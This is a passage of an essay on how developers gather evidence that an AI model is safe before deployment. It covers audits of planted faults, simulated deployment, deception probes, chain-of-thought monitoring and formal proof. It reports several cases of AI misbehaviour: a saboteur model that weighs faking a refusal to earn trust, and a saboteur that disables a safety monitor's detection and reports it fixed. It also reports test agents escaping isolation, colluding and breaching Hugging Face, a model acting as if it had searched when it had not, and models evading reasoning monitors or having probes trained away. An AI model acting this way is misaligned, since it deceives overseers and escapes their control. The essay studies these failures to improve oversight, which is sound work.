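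Researchers have tried to find such trends in evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) drew on 15 models of 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, but left out the Qwen family because its results were anomalous. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) included Qwen. It reports how well a simple classifier could tell from a model's activations whether the model was being tested, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Qwen 2.5, the best score rose from 0.71 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.79 at 3 billion, then fell to 0.69 at 7 billion. For Gemma 2, it fell with each increase in size. Extrapolating from the Qwen models of up to 3 billion parameters would have wrongly predicted a rise at 7 billion.

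Repairs may carry over to larger models better than measurements do. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents invent training methods against ten common faults, such as deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in a document. The agents worked on models of about 2 to 7 billion parameters, with roughly half an hour of training per attempt. For all ten faults, a leading method still helped when the researchers applied it to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The agents had to improve scores on several benchmarks at once, and methods tuned to a single benchmark did not generalize. The models already had these faults, which makes the result more realistic than one from planted faults. But public benchmarks could measure all ten, and the increase in model size was small.

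### Planting a fault and looking for it

If auditors examine an ordinary model for a hidden objective and find none, they can't tell whether the model has none or their method missed it. A model organism, which is a model with a deliberately planted fault, removes this doubt. Researchers confirm that the model shows the fault, then give the model to investigators who don't know what the fault is. The share of these models in which the investigators find the fault is the method's detection rate. Researchers can also try a repair and check whether the fault remains.

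*Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024, tested whether safety training removes planted faults. They trained models with backdoors, meaning bad behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, and found that the backdoors could survive safety training. The experiment did not show that ordinary training would produce such a fault.

Two years later, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested detection on a larger scale. The researchers started from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and chose 14 behaviours, including constant flattery, a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and faking solutions to impossible programming problems. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that displayed it or on invented documents that described it. The models often confessed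 when asked, so the researchers used two methods of training them not to. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. In each attempt, it questioned a model, sometimes with an extra tool, and then made ten guesses. The attempt succeeded if one guess was right. The agent made 16 attempts on each model with each tool. It succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts with ordinary chat alone and 58 per cent with the best tool. That tool had another model write many openings, which the model under investigation continued as plain text, outside the chat format.

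Success rates differed widely between training methods. The best tool succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time against models trained on documents. The average over all tools was 22 per cent against models trained on conversations and then given the stronger training against confession, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points on these models. One tool, which altered the models' activations to make them more honest, made results worse overall, because the models admitted to faults they didn't have and the investigator followed false leads. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that nobody knows which kind of training produces models most like a future frontier model. A developer therefore can't tell which of these detection rates to expect. The investigator also knew there was something to find, whereas an auditor of a new model has to decide whether anything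 is wrong.

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones because the narrow training used to plant them leaves clear traces in a model's activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 model organisms built from seven models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. They ran random web text through each model before and after the narrow training, and averaged the difference in its activations over the first five tokens. When they added this difference to the model's activations as it wrote, its text resembled the training data. For example, a model trained on false facts about baking answered an unrelated request with cake recipes. An AI investigator given these clues was more than twice as good at identifying the general subject of the training as investigators that could only chat with the model,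 and over 30 times better at identifying the details.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace comes from training on many examples about the same subject. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the trace, but sometimes weakened the planted behaviour too. A hidden objective that developed gradually over months of varied training might leave no such trace, so detection rates measured on model organisms may overstate how often such an objective would be found.

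### Simulating deployment

The most direct rehearsal uses recordings of real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, with identifying details removed.
2. Cut each one off after a message from the user, and have the new model write the next reply.
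3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Count the known kinds, and treat the counts as a forecast.
5. If the company releases the model, run the same count on real conversations and compare.

They tried this on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, tracking 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84 per cent of the time. For the kinds of forbidden content that OpenAI also tests with a set of deliberately difficult prompts, the simulation was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for the prompts. The simulation did much less well against a forecast that every rate would stay the same as in the previous model. For GPT-5.4, it beat that forecast for only 11 of the 20 kinds and was no better overall,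 partly because many rates had hardly changed. Replaying real conversations also removed most of the clues that could show a model it was being tested.

The largest error was for a behavior the researchers call calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases in 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the true figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the environment, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

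Agents are the hardest to simulate perfectly because they may use tools hundreds of times in one task. The researchers had a second model imitate the tools, and gave it the record of the original session, the code from that time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge that compared real and simulated sessions mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. When the second model didn't have these aids, the judge made that mistake 11.6 per cent of the time.

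Even a perfect copy of the environment contains only what past users did with past models. Williams and colleagues say that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. They also warn against treating their results as evidence about models with very different abilities. For example, if the old model couldn't operate a company's servers, nobody asked it to, so the recordings contain no chance to misuse those servers.

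### Measuring what a simulation covered

Engineers who test computer chips and self-driving vehicles have long had to find the situations their simulations missed. They list the situations that matter and count how many the tests have reached, a method called coverage-driven verification. Design & Reuse's *EDA, AVs Find Common Language* describes two measures used for chips. Code coverage is the share of the design's code that the tests exercise, and functional coverage is how thoroughly they exercise the chip's functions. Foretellix (2016), a company that applies the method to vehicles, argues that most complex systems need large numbers of randomized tests, because formal verification and hand-written tests are enough only in limited cases.

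To test a vehicle, engineers might list types of weather, types of road and the behaviour of other drivers. Each combination they care about, such as rain on a roundabout, is called a "bucket". A program generates random scenarios, and automatic checks flag the failures. Engineers then aim the next tests at buckets that have no tests yet or many failures. If a failure depends on something that isn't on their lists, such as low sun, they add it.

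Yoav Hollander, one of the method's originators, has proposed two uses of it for AI. In the first, which Hollander (2025) calls the V&V Method, people would have a very capable AI design a limited machine for a dangerous task, rather than do the task itself, and test the machine in simulation until the coverage figures and a safety case satisfied human operators, who could veto its use. He concedes that this still relies on the AI obeying. In the second, described in *Coverage-Driven Alignment* (2026) on the Foretellix CTO Blog, he applies the map to the AI model itself. He suggests six dimensions, among them the kind of temptation, the model's role and the severity of the situation. With five values each, these would give 15,625 full combinations, but testers who took the dimensions two at a time and randomized the rest would have only 375 buckets. His three example buckets use made-up figures.

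| Temptation | Model's role | Tests run, as a share of those planned | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | Chief executive | 23% | 0.5% |
| Self-preservation | Assistant | 100% | 1.1% |
| Reputation | Researcher | 95% | 5.2% |

The chief executive role would look the safest without the third column, even though testers have run less than a quarter of the tests they planned for it. After the security incidents of summer 2026, the Foretellix CTO Blog extended the proposal to training. When a serious fault appears, developers would go back to the last version they believe is good, change the training, test the result against the map, and repeat until it passes. They would record unchecked areas as remaining risk.

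High coverage doesn't guarantee that the tests find faults. *CovR* (2026) reports a way of generating chip tests that improved coverage by 18.95 per cent but the detection of planted bugs by only 1.19 per cent. A test can reach the right situation and still miss the fault if the check doesn't recognize it. The situations chosen for testing may also leave out an important one. Hollander's example is an AI chief executive that quietly fixes prices with a competitor because nobody thought to forbid it or test for it. Some researchers have tried to avoid choosing these situations by hand and instead count how many of a network's neurons the tests activate, but *RACC* (2026) notes that the usual measures of this kind were meant for small networks and become impractical for large language models.

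Coverage is least useful against deception. A model with a hidden objective might search for the one situation that its engineers forgot, which a car doesn't do. Hollander compares this to computer security, where an attacker goes straight for the worst case and average failure rates mean little. In *When is misalignment just a bug*, on the Foretellix CTO Blog, he says he is much less confident that his methods can help with strategic deception than with other faults.

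### Releasing in small stages

In a staged release, a developer gives the model to a few users, or switches on only some of its abilities, and watches what happens. If the results match the forecast, the developer widens access. Otherwise, the developer withdraws the model and repairs it. Hollander suggests recording which buckets real use falls into, passing difficult cases to a person, and halting the deployment if real use looks very different from the tests. A staged release uses real people and tools, so it avoids the errors of a simulated environment.

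A small first stage can miss rare failures because it is a small sample. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 1 per cent chance of appearing in a first stage of 100,000, but will occur about 100 times in the first billion. Missing it is acceptable if people can survive the first few failures and repair them.

The method fails when a stage can't be reversed. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but cannot recall published weights, dangerous instructions that a user has copied, or a copy that the model has made of itself elsewhere. Each stage also has to last long enough for faults to appear and for people to understand them. If a model were waiting for a real opportunity to seize power, the first stage that offered one would be the critical attempt, even if it differed little from the stage before.

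### What decides whether a rehearsal carries over

Rehearsals differ from deployment in the system's capability, its opportunity to do harm, its awareness of being tested and the scale at which it operates. *AuditBench* does not match a dangerous deployment in any of these respects.

| Difference | In *AuditBench* | In a one-shot deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | An open model with 70 billion parameters | A model that may be more capable than its auditors |
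| Opportunity to do harm | A conversation, with no access to outside systems | Access to real systems, and perhaps a chance to escape control |
| Knowledge of being tested | Training to deny the behaviour, but not to recognize audits | A possible ability to recognize audits and behave well in them |
| Scale | One investigation at a time, with a fixed limit on its length | Many copies working for months, perhaps together |

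Because all four differences make the real case harder, the failures in *AuditBench* are more informative than the successes. If a tool can't find a planted fault in a weaker model that doesn't check for signs of an audit, there is little reason to trust it with a stronger one that does. A tool that finds the fault has passed only the easier test. However, Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models specifically to withstand questioning, and a model that became misaligned by accident might withstand it less well.

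Researchers could measure part of the gap by changing one condition at a time, for instance by repeating the experiment on larger and larger models and seeing how quickly the detection rate falls. They could also vary the length of the investigation or the number of copies. They can't safely match the opportunity for harm that a model would have in real use, because a test that gives a capable model a real chance to do harm is itself dangerous.

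### When the test itself does harm

Williams and colleagues simulate an agent's tools because an unreleased model acting on live systems may leak secrets or damage files during the test meant to predict such harm.

Something like this happened in July 2026, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, with fewer safeguards than its products have, in environments it had meant to isolate from the internet. The agents got out, exchanged information with one another, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI found that the agents were mainly trying to cheat by looking for solutions to the test.

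OpenAI had a chance to learn from an earlier, smaller failure, but its staff repaired only the part they understood. One of its teams noticed agents using the internet without permission in late May, and security staff rebuilt the affected system after an outage in early July. The people in charge of that repair did not know how far the agents' communication had gone. The tests resumed, the agents were back in contact with one another by 8 July, and they were inside Hugging Face's systems within days. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

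The agents obtained a limited amount of Hugging Face's private data, and OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected. OpenAI delayed some of its training afterwards and calls the incident a "warning shot". That description is fair because people could still investigate and make changes, which they might not be able to do if a more capable system escaped in the same way.

This test was much closer to a real deployment than *AuditBench* in opportunity and scale, because many agents worked together and reached systems that other people depended on. Yet OpenAI had not released the research model that did most of the damage, and had no plans to. Agents had first left messages for one another during a training run in May, before these tests began. Developers who plan to collect evidence of safety before taking the irreversible step are assuming that collecting the evidence is reversible.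 For a system that can break out of its test environment, the critical attempt may come the first time anyone runs it with access to tools, and the developer needs good evidence before then that the environment will contain it.

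## Inspecting what happens inside a model

In all these rehearsals, developers judge a model by its behaviour, and a model that recognises a test can mislead them. Researchers have therefore tried to examine the computations that produce that behaviour.

### Why behaviour can't establish an absence

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) describe a model they trained to sabotage Anthropic, their employer. In one test, a simulated employee ordered it to release another AI model without authorization and cited an emergency override. The model looked up the override, found that it did not exist, and refused. A tester who saw only the refusal would have recorded a pass. But the model had written in its reasoning that its real goal was sabotage, and that if this was a test, refusing might earn it trust and more freedom to do damage later.

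A model with no such goal would also have refused and left the same record. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, conclude that good test results can't put an upper limit on the chance that a model has a hidden property. The rule for updating odds shows why:

odds of a hidden objective after the tests = odds before × P(clean record | hidden objective) / P(clean record | no hidden objective).

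If a model hides its objective perfectly, it is as likely to produce a clean test record as a model with no hidden objective, so a clean record doesn't change the odds that it has one, however many trials the testers run. Few models hide anything perfectly, so a clean record is usually some evidence, but it is weakest for the models that are best at hiding.

Seth and Sankarapu sort safety claims by the evidence they need.

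| Claim | Evidence from behaviour | Evidence from the model's internals |
|---|---|---|
| Bias or robustness stays within stated limits | Sufficient | Not needed |
| The model has a certain capability | Sufficient | Not needed |
| The model has no hidden objective | Insufficient | Needed |
| The model does not deceive | Insufficient | Needed |

A tester can show that a model can write malware by getting it to write some, but failing to get any doesn't show that the model lacks the ability. Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if independent parties can't reproduce the check or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support the claim, though the claim may still be true.

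Seth and Sankarapu also reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and other policy documents, and found that outside evaluators with their usual access could not fully check the safety claims in any of them. California's SB-53, for example, requires developers to report how they assess catastrophic risks, but accepts their own tests and documents as evidence. The ratings of these documents depend partly on judgement, and Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 against the original legal text. Their thesis is narrower than their title suggests. They consider behavioural tests often adequate for moderate risks that testers can break down into measurable parts, and they don't think interpretability is mature enough to close the gap by itself.

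### How the tools work

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which every layer of the network updates. Most interpretability tools read or change these numbers.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads them. To build one for deception, researchers collect responses that they have labelled honest or deceptive and record the activations h at one layer, often at the last token of the response. They then choose weights w and a constant b so that

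score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

comes out close to 1 for the deceptive responses and close to 0 for the honest ones. Finally they set a threshold, such as the score that only 1 per cent of honest responses exceed. A probe is cheap enough to run on every response. However, it needs labelled examples of the thing it is meant to find, and a high score shows only that the activations contain some information, not that the model acts on it.

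Sparse autoencoders need no labels. Single neurons are hard to interpret because a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition, so one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of entries from a large dictionary,

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ,

where each d is a fixed direction and nearly all the f values are zero for any one token. Training rewards the autoencoder for reproducing h accurately and penalises it for using many entries at once. Researchers look at the texts that activate an entry most strongly and give it a name, such as "criticism of regulation". An auditor can then browse for features that nobody thought to look for. But the names are interpretations, and the dictionary may lack an entry for the thing that matters.

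Activation patching tests which parts of a model cause a behaviour. Suppose a model refuses to give a recipe for a nerve agent but answers a similarly worded request for a bread recipe. Researchers run the nerve agent request again, but replace the activations at one place in the network with those recorded during the bread request. If the model stops refusing, the refusal depends on something at that place. They repeat this across the network to find the components involved. The method works only for behaviour that researchers have already seen, so it cannot find a hidden objective that has never affected the output.

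Researchers can also compare a model before and after a stage of training to see what the training changed. Minder and colleagues used this method to find the traces of narrow training in model organisms. It requires the earlier version of the model, which a company may not want to share with outsiders. A fault that was already in the earlier version won't show up as a difference.

The last tool is the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. A person or another model can read it without access to the activations, and it exposed the saboteur that refused the order. But the model writes this text, so in that respect it is more like behaviour than the inside of the network. Monitors can rely on it only if the model has to reason in writing to do the task and doesn't adjust the writing for its readers.

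### What deception probes detect

The best-known results for deception probes come from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who tested them in 2025 on situations in which a model had something to conceal. Seth and Sankarapu report that the probes achieved an AUROC of between 0.96 and 0.999. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive response higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is chance. With the threshold set to flag 1 per cent of honest responses, the probes detected 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive ones.

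These rates are for single responses, so if deception is rare, most of the responses the probe flags will be honest. For example, if one response in 10,000 is deceptive, a million responses include 100 deceptive ones, and the probe flags at least 95 of them. It also flags about 10,000 honest responses, so only about one flagged response in a hundred is deceptive. A developer can still use such a probe to choose responses for closer study if someone has another way to tell which ones are deceptive.

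*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) examined whether a probe that works on one kind of deception works on another. The study used four of Google's Gemma 3 models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, and three sets of examples: false answers to factual questions, deception in role-play, and statements that contradicted what the model otherwise seemed to believe. These are the AUROC scores for the largest model.

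| Probe trained on | Tested on false answers | Tested on role-play | Tested on contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Each probe was almost perfect on the kind of deception it was built to detect and mostly useless on the others. A score of 0.15 is worse than guessing, because it means the probe usually rated the honest statement as more deceptive.

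Changes of style also made the probes fail. When the largest model answered like a pirate or Shakespeare, for instance, the probes did no better than chance. Kumar fixed this by adding examples in four styles to the training data, which raised the average score to 0.98 on four styles that were not in the training data. Broader training data therefore solves part of the problem, but Kumar tested this only on changes of style, not on new kinds of deception.

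One of his checks makes it unclear what the probes were detecting. In 29 to 41 per cent of the examples meant to show false answers, the model had answered correctly despite being instructed to lie. The probe separated these from honest responses just as well as it separated real lies. It may have detected an intention to deceive, or only the presence of an instruction to do so. A model that deceives for reasons of its own would have no such instruction in its prompt. Kumar says that all existing benchmarks for deception probes, including his, produce deception by changing the prompt.

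Probes transfer poorly between kinds of deception, so using a separate probe for each kind might help. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) tested this and reports that the probe built for a given kind ranked among the top three at detecting it in only 8 of 16 cases. The experiments covered conversations and question answering, and it is unclear whether such probes would work on agents that plan and use tools.

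Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack the examples they need to test any deception detector properly. The dangerous kind of deception is strategic, meaning that the model tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. They compare the problem to interpreting a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be planning to mislead its owner, or it may simply have learned that whining opens the door. Similarly, a model with a planted backdoor may behave badly without intending to, and a model that plays a liar may only be following instructions. A detector that works on these cases might fail on a model that deceives strategically.

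Smith and colleagues suggest changing what the model believes about its audience and checking whether its behaviour changes to match. They accept that a detector trained on simple cases could generalise to complicated ones, as has often happened in machine learning. But researchers would need some confirmed cases of strategic deception to test whether it does.

Developers can also make a probe unreliable by training against it. Kumar cites a 2025 experiment in which Gupta and Jenner trained a model to keep its deceptive outputs while lowering a probe's scores, after which the probe detected deception no better than chance. Nobody had tested whether a new probe, trained on the altered model, would detect the deception. Until someone does, developers who want to use a probe as evidence have good reason to keep it out of training.

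### Auditing games

Researchers use a probe to look for one known thing, but an auditor has to work out what might be wrong with a model. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic set up such an audit as a game. They trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training without doing what the developers wanted, and then trained it to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams that tried to identify the objective succeeded. According to Seth and Sankarapu, the teams with interpretability tools did much better than the team that had no access to the data. This result is encouraging, but the comparison includes only one team with restricted access and doesn't separate the value of the tools from the value of the data.

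People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that can repeat it many times. An agent with chat, interpretability and data analysis tools found the hidden objective in 13 per cent of attempts under realistic conditions. It often stuck to an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 per cent. Success depended on interpretability tools and a tool for searching the training data. In another case, the agent guessed from the model's internals that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by talking to it.

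Anthropic also built an agent that writes tests for a named behaviour. In 88 per cent of runs, its test distinguished a model with the behaviour from one without it. A third agent, which looked for any worrying behaviour, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, although a person had to read the many suspicious conversations it collected. The researchers developed the investigating agent on the same game they used to test it, so its 42 per cent may overstate how well it would do elsewhere.

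*AuditBench* reported less favourable results for tools that use a model's internals. Sheshadri and colleagues tested five of them. Among models given the weaker training against confession, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on those trained on documents, but made almost no difference on those trained on conversations. On models given the stronger training, they lowered the rate by three or four percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall on any type of model.

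Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools often turned up useful clues that the investigating agent failed to use. For a model that faked solutions to programming problems, a sparse autoencoder showed features related to the format of programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the fault. In another case, the autoencoder showed features about AI regulation and criticism of government, and the agent found the model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 without the tool. But two tools that used only the model's outputs found the bias in 15 of 16.

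Treutlein and colleagues ran a test closer to the audits Anthropic carries out before a release. They gave a human auditor three saboteur models and two ordinary ones without saying which was which. An automated agent produced about 2,100 conversations with each model, and the auditor had two hours to study the results. He identified all five correctly. He put the chance that each saboteur was trying to sabotage the company above 97 per cent, but he also had some suspicions about the ordinary models.

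Working alone, the automated agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. It flagged individual incriminating conversations with the other two, but lost them when it averaged and summarised thousands of conversations. One saboteur, asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, made the monitor's detection functions return nothing and reported the problem as fixed. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide from an audit, so the result shows that Anthropic can catch a model that sabotages openly. A saboteur that behaved well whenever it suspected an audit would be much harder to find.

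### How much a negative result is worth

Suppose that a company has a test that examines a whole model for a hidden objective and either raises an alarm or clears it. Suppose also that 10 per cent of models like the one in question have such an objective, that the test detects 95 per cent of these, and that it raises a false alarm for 1 per cent of the rest. Out of 1,000 models, 100 have a hidden objective, and the test clears 5 of them by mistake. It also clears 891 of the 900 harmless ones. The chance that a cleared model has a hidden objective is therefore

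5 / (5 + 891) ≈ 0.6 per cent,

down from 10 per cent. An alarm would be strong evidence too, since 95 of the 104 models that set it off have a hidden objective.

Whether 0.6 per cent is low enough for a one-shot deployment depends on how serious a failure would be. But the company can claim 0.6 per cent only if the test's error rates hold for the new model. A negative result quickly becomes less informative if the detection rate falls and the other numbers stay the same.

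| Detection rate on the new model | Where the rate comes from | Chance that a cleared model has a hidden objective |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | The hypothetical test | 0.6% |
| 58% | The best tool in *AuditBench* | 4.5% |
| 22% | The average tool on the hardest models in *AuditBench* | 8% |
| 1% | A model that sets off the alarm no more often than a harmless one | 10% |

If a model can fully evade the test, the company learns nothing from it and the chance is still 10 per cent. The absence argument therefore applies to internal tests as well as behavioural ones. Looking inside a model helps only if a hidden objective leaves a trace that the tool can detect.

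Researchers would also need many models to establish the error rates. By the 3/n rule for clean trials, they would have to find the fault in every one of about 60 model organisms to show that a test detects at least 95 per cent of hidden objectives. To show that false alarms are below 1 per cent, they would need about 300 harmless models without a single alarm, and some way of knowing that those models were harmless. *AuditBench* covers only 14 behaviours, and Treutlein and colleagues had two harmless models for comparison. Even a much larger collection would give the detection rate only for planted faults, which may be easier to find than natural ones. Nobody knows, also, whether 10 per cent is a reasonable starting point.

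### The decline of the chain of thought

Until recently, reading a model's chain of thought looked like the inspection method that would be hardest for the model to evade. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a study that OpenAI publicised in March 2026, which tested whether models could follow instructions about how to reason. One task was to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in the reasoning. Most of the models succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded in 0.3 per cent of long chains. When GPT-5.2 was told to avoid the word "XOR", it used the word, noticed the mistake in its own reasoning, and then used it four more times. OpenAI found this encouraging because a model with so little control over its reasoning probably can't keep a plan out of it.

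GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, was much better at this. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that in chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed such instructions in 60.9 per cent of cases, against 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. When Astra had information that someone was monitoring its reasoning, it sometimes wrote much less of it. In some successful simulated attacks, it wrote no reasoning at all and issued only tool commands. The model card, as quoted by The Stack, reports a "substantial decrease" from earlier models in how well monitors can follow Astra's reasoning.

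Part of the cause may be a design change. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* explains that OpenAI altered its architecture so that a model can think for longer before it writes each token of its reasoning. This seems to make models more capable, but their written reasoning may include less of their thinking.

OpenAI points out that most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests in which it told Astra to evade the monitor. It found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and suggests that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. Financial Express reports that Astra set off about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks.

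These are reasonable replies for the present, since a model that must write down a complicated plan to carry it out still gives monitors something to read. But a more capable model needs written reasoning for fewer tasks. The lower number of warnings is also less reassuring if the monitor relied on reasoning that Astra no longer writes down. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the next version of Astra is even better at evading monitors in some tests and shows more signs of recognising evaluations. He expects this kind of monitoring to lose most of its value in the cases that matter, but grants that monitors that see both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

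OpenAI is looking into monitoring activations instead, which again raises the problem of getting labelled examples. In 2025, Smith and colleagues thought the chain of thought could supply reliable labels for the models of the time, but doubted this would last. If models stop writing down their intentions, researchers will lose a source of labelled examples for their probes just as they come to depend on probes more.

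### Can several weak tools make a strong one?

Sparse autoencoders have disappointed many of the people who worked on them. Seth and Sankarapu cite several studies in which they did worse than linear probes at practical tasks, and one that questioned whether they beat random baselines. A team at Google DeepMind made them a lower priority in 2025 after negative results of its own. Seth and Sankarapu conclude that no single tool is reliable enough, and propose that developers support a claim with three kinds of evidence at once:

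1. A linear probe that detects when the behaviour in question is called for, with an AUROC of at least 0.95.
2. A patching experiment that finds the components responsible and shows that disabling them has a large effect.
3. A comparison showing that the mechanism appeared during safety training and was not there before.

An independent verifier would repeat all three on secure hardware that keeps the model's weights secret, and would publish the result even if the check failed.

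Combining inspection tools works best if they fail for different reasons. If each of two tests misses 5 per cent of faulty models and the misses are independent, only 0.25 per cent of faulty models get past both. If the same kind of concealment defeats both tests, 5 per cent may still get past. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that a developer could train a model to have a tidy internal representation that satisfies the verifier but has little to do with how the model behaves in use.

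A more basic limitation is that their scheme covers claims of the form "the model reliably does X in context C", such as refusing detailed help with biological weapons. A verifier can look for the mechanism behind a refusal because the refusal can be observed. If a model has a hidden objective that nobody has identified, the verifier has no specified behaviour X to trace to a mechanism. The scheme would improve the evidence for claims that testers can already examine through behaviour, but it would not by itself establish the absences at the bottom of Seth and Sankarapu's table.

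*The Open-Box Fallacy*, an anonymous paper, argues that internal evidence should not decide whether a system goes into use. Hospitals, for example, let surgeons operate without a theory of how their brains work. The paper cites a clinical study that found a gap of 53 percentage points between how often a model's internals contained information about a hazard and how often its output reflected it, so knowing what a model represents may not tell a hospital what the model will do. The paper recommends judging each use separately, with monitoring, accountability and a way to withdraw permission. This approach is sensible for most uses of AI, but it depends on being able to withdraw permission after something goes wrong, which a one-shot deployment rules out.

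Anthropic has been more optimistic about interpretability than most of its competitors. Seth and Sankarapu cite *AuditBench* and the sabotage audit, both from 2026, among the evidence that auditors with good access can find hidden objectives and open sabotage. Both studies support auditing in general more than they support looking inside models, because the best tools in *AuditBench* used only outputs and the sabotage audit relied on conversations and the reasoning in them. Some of the newer internal tools did do better than sparse autoencoders. One is the activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions in plain language about another model's activations, which helped the auditing agent find the bias against AI regulation in 14 of 16 attempts. Sheshadri and colleagues also expect that more capable agents may make better use of the clues that today's agents waste, in which case some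 of the disappointing results are due more to the agents than to the tools.

Seth and Sankarapu think that verifiers could already run probes and small patching experiments on secure hardware for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They consider full patching on models above 405 billion parameters out of reach for now. Their goal for 2028 is a 72-hour audit whose results a company could include in a submission under the EU's AI Act. They would reconsider their position if, over the next two or three years, behavioural tests routinely detected hidden objectives without internal evidence, or if trials showed that internal evidence was no better than behavioural tests at telling a well-behaved model from a sophisticated deceiver.

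## What mathematical proof can guarantee

Testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried, and inspection tools find only faults that leave traces they can detect. A mathematical proof can cover every input a program could receive, including a rare trigger that testers would never find. Engineers have written such proofs for a few important programs, at great expense, and AI systems have recently made the proofs much cheaper to write. It is less clear what to prove about an AI system itself.

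### Specification, proof and checker

Suppose a programmer wants to prove that a program sorts lists of numbers correctly. The specification might say that each number in the output must be at least as large as the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list provably meets this specification for every input. To rule this out, the programmer also has to specify that the output contains the same numbers as the input. A proof checker would not detect the missing condition, because it only checks the program against the written specification.

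The best-known proof about a working system concerns seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can do with the machine. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *seL4*, report a proof that runs from an abstract specification down to 8,700 lines of code in the language C. The specification states what the kernel must do in response to each request, but not how. The proof shows that

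behaviours of the C program ⊆ behaviours the specification allows,

so the program never does anything the specification forbids, whatever sequence of requests it receives. The checker is a program called Isabelle, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. People have to trust the checker and read the specification, but they don't have to follow the proof.

The proof was very large for its time. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, puts it at 200,000 lines for 7,500 lines of verified C, or about 27 lines of proof per line of code. The whole project took about 25 person-years, including the design of the kernel and much new research. About twelve of those person-years went into verifying the kernel itself, and most of the rest went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse.

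Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the boot code and 600 lines of assembly code (instructions written directly for the processor) were correct. The seL4 project no longer has to assume that the compiler is correct at moderate levels of optimisation, because a tool now checks its output automatically. People still review the assembly code, the boot code and the handling of the processor's caches by hand. Trustworthy Systems also warns that users may expect more of the kernel than the proved properties cover. For example, if a specification doesn't mention time, one program may be able to pass secrets to another by varying how long it keeps the processor busy.

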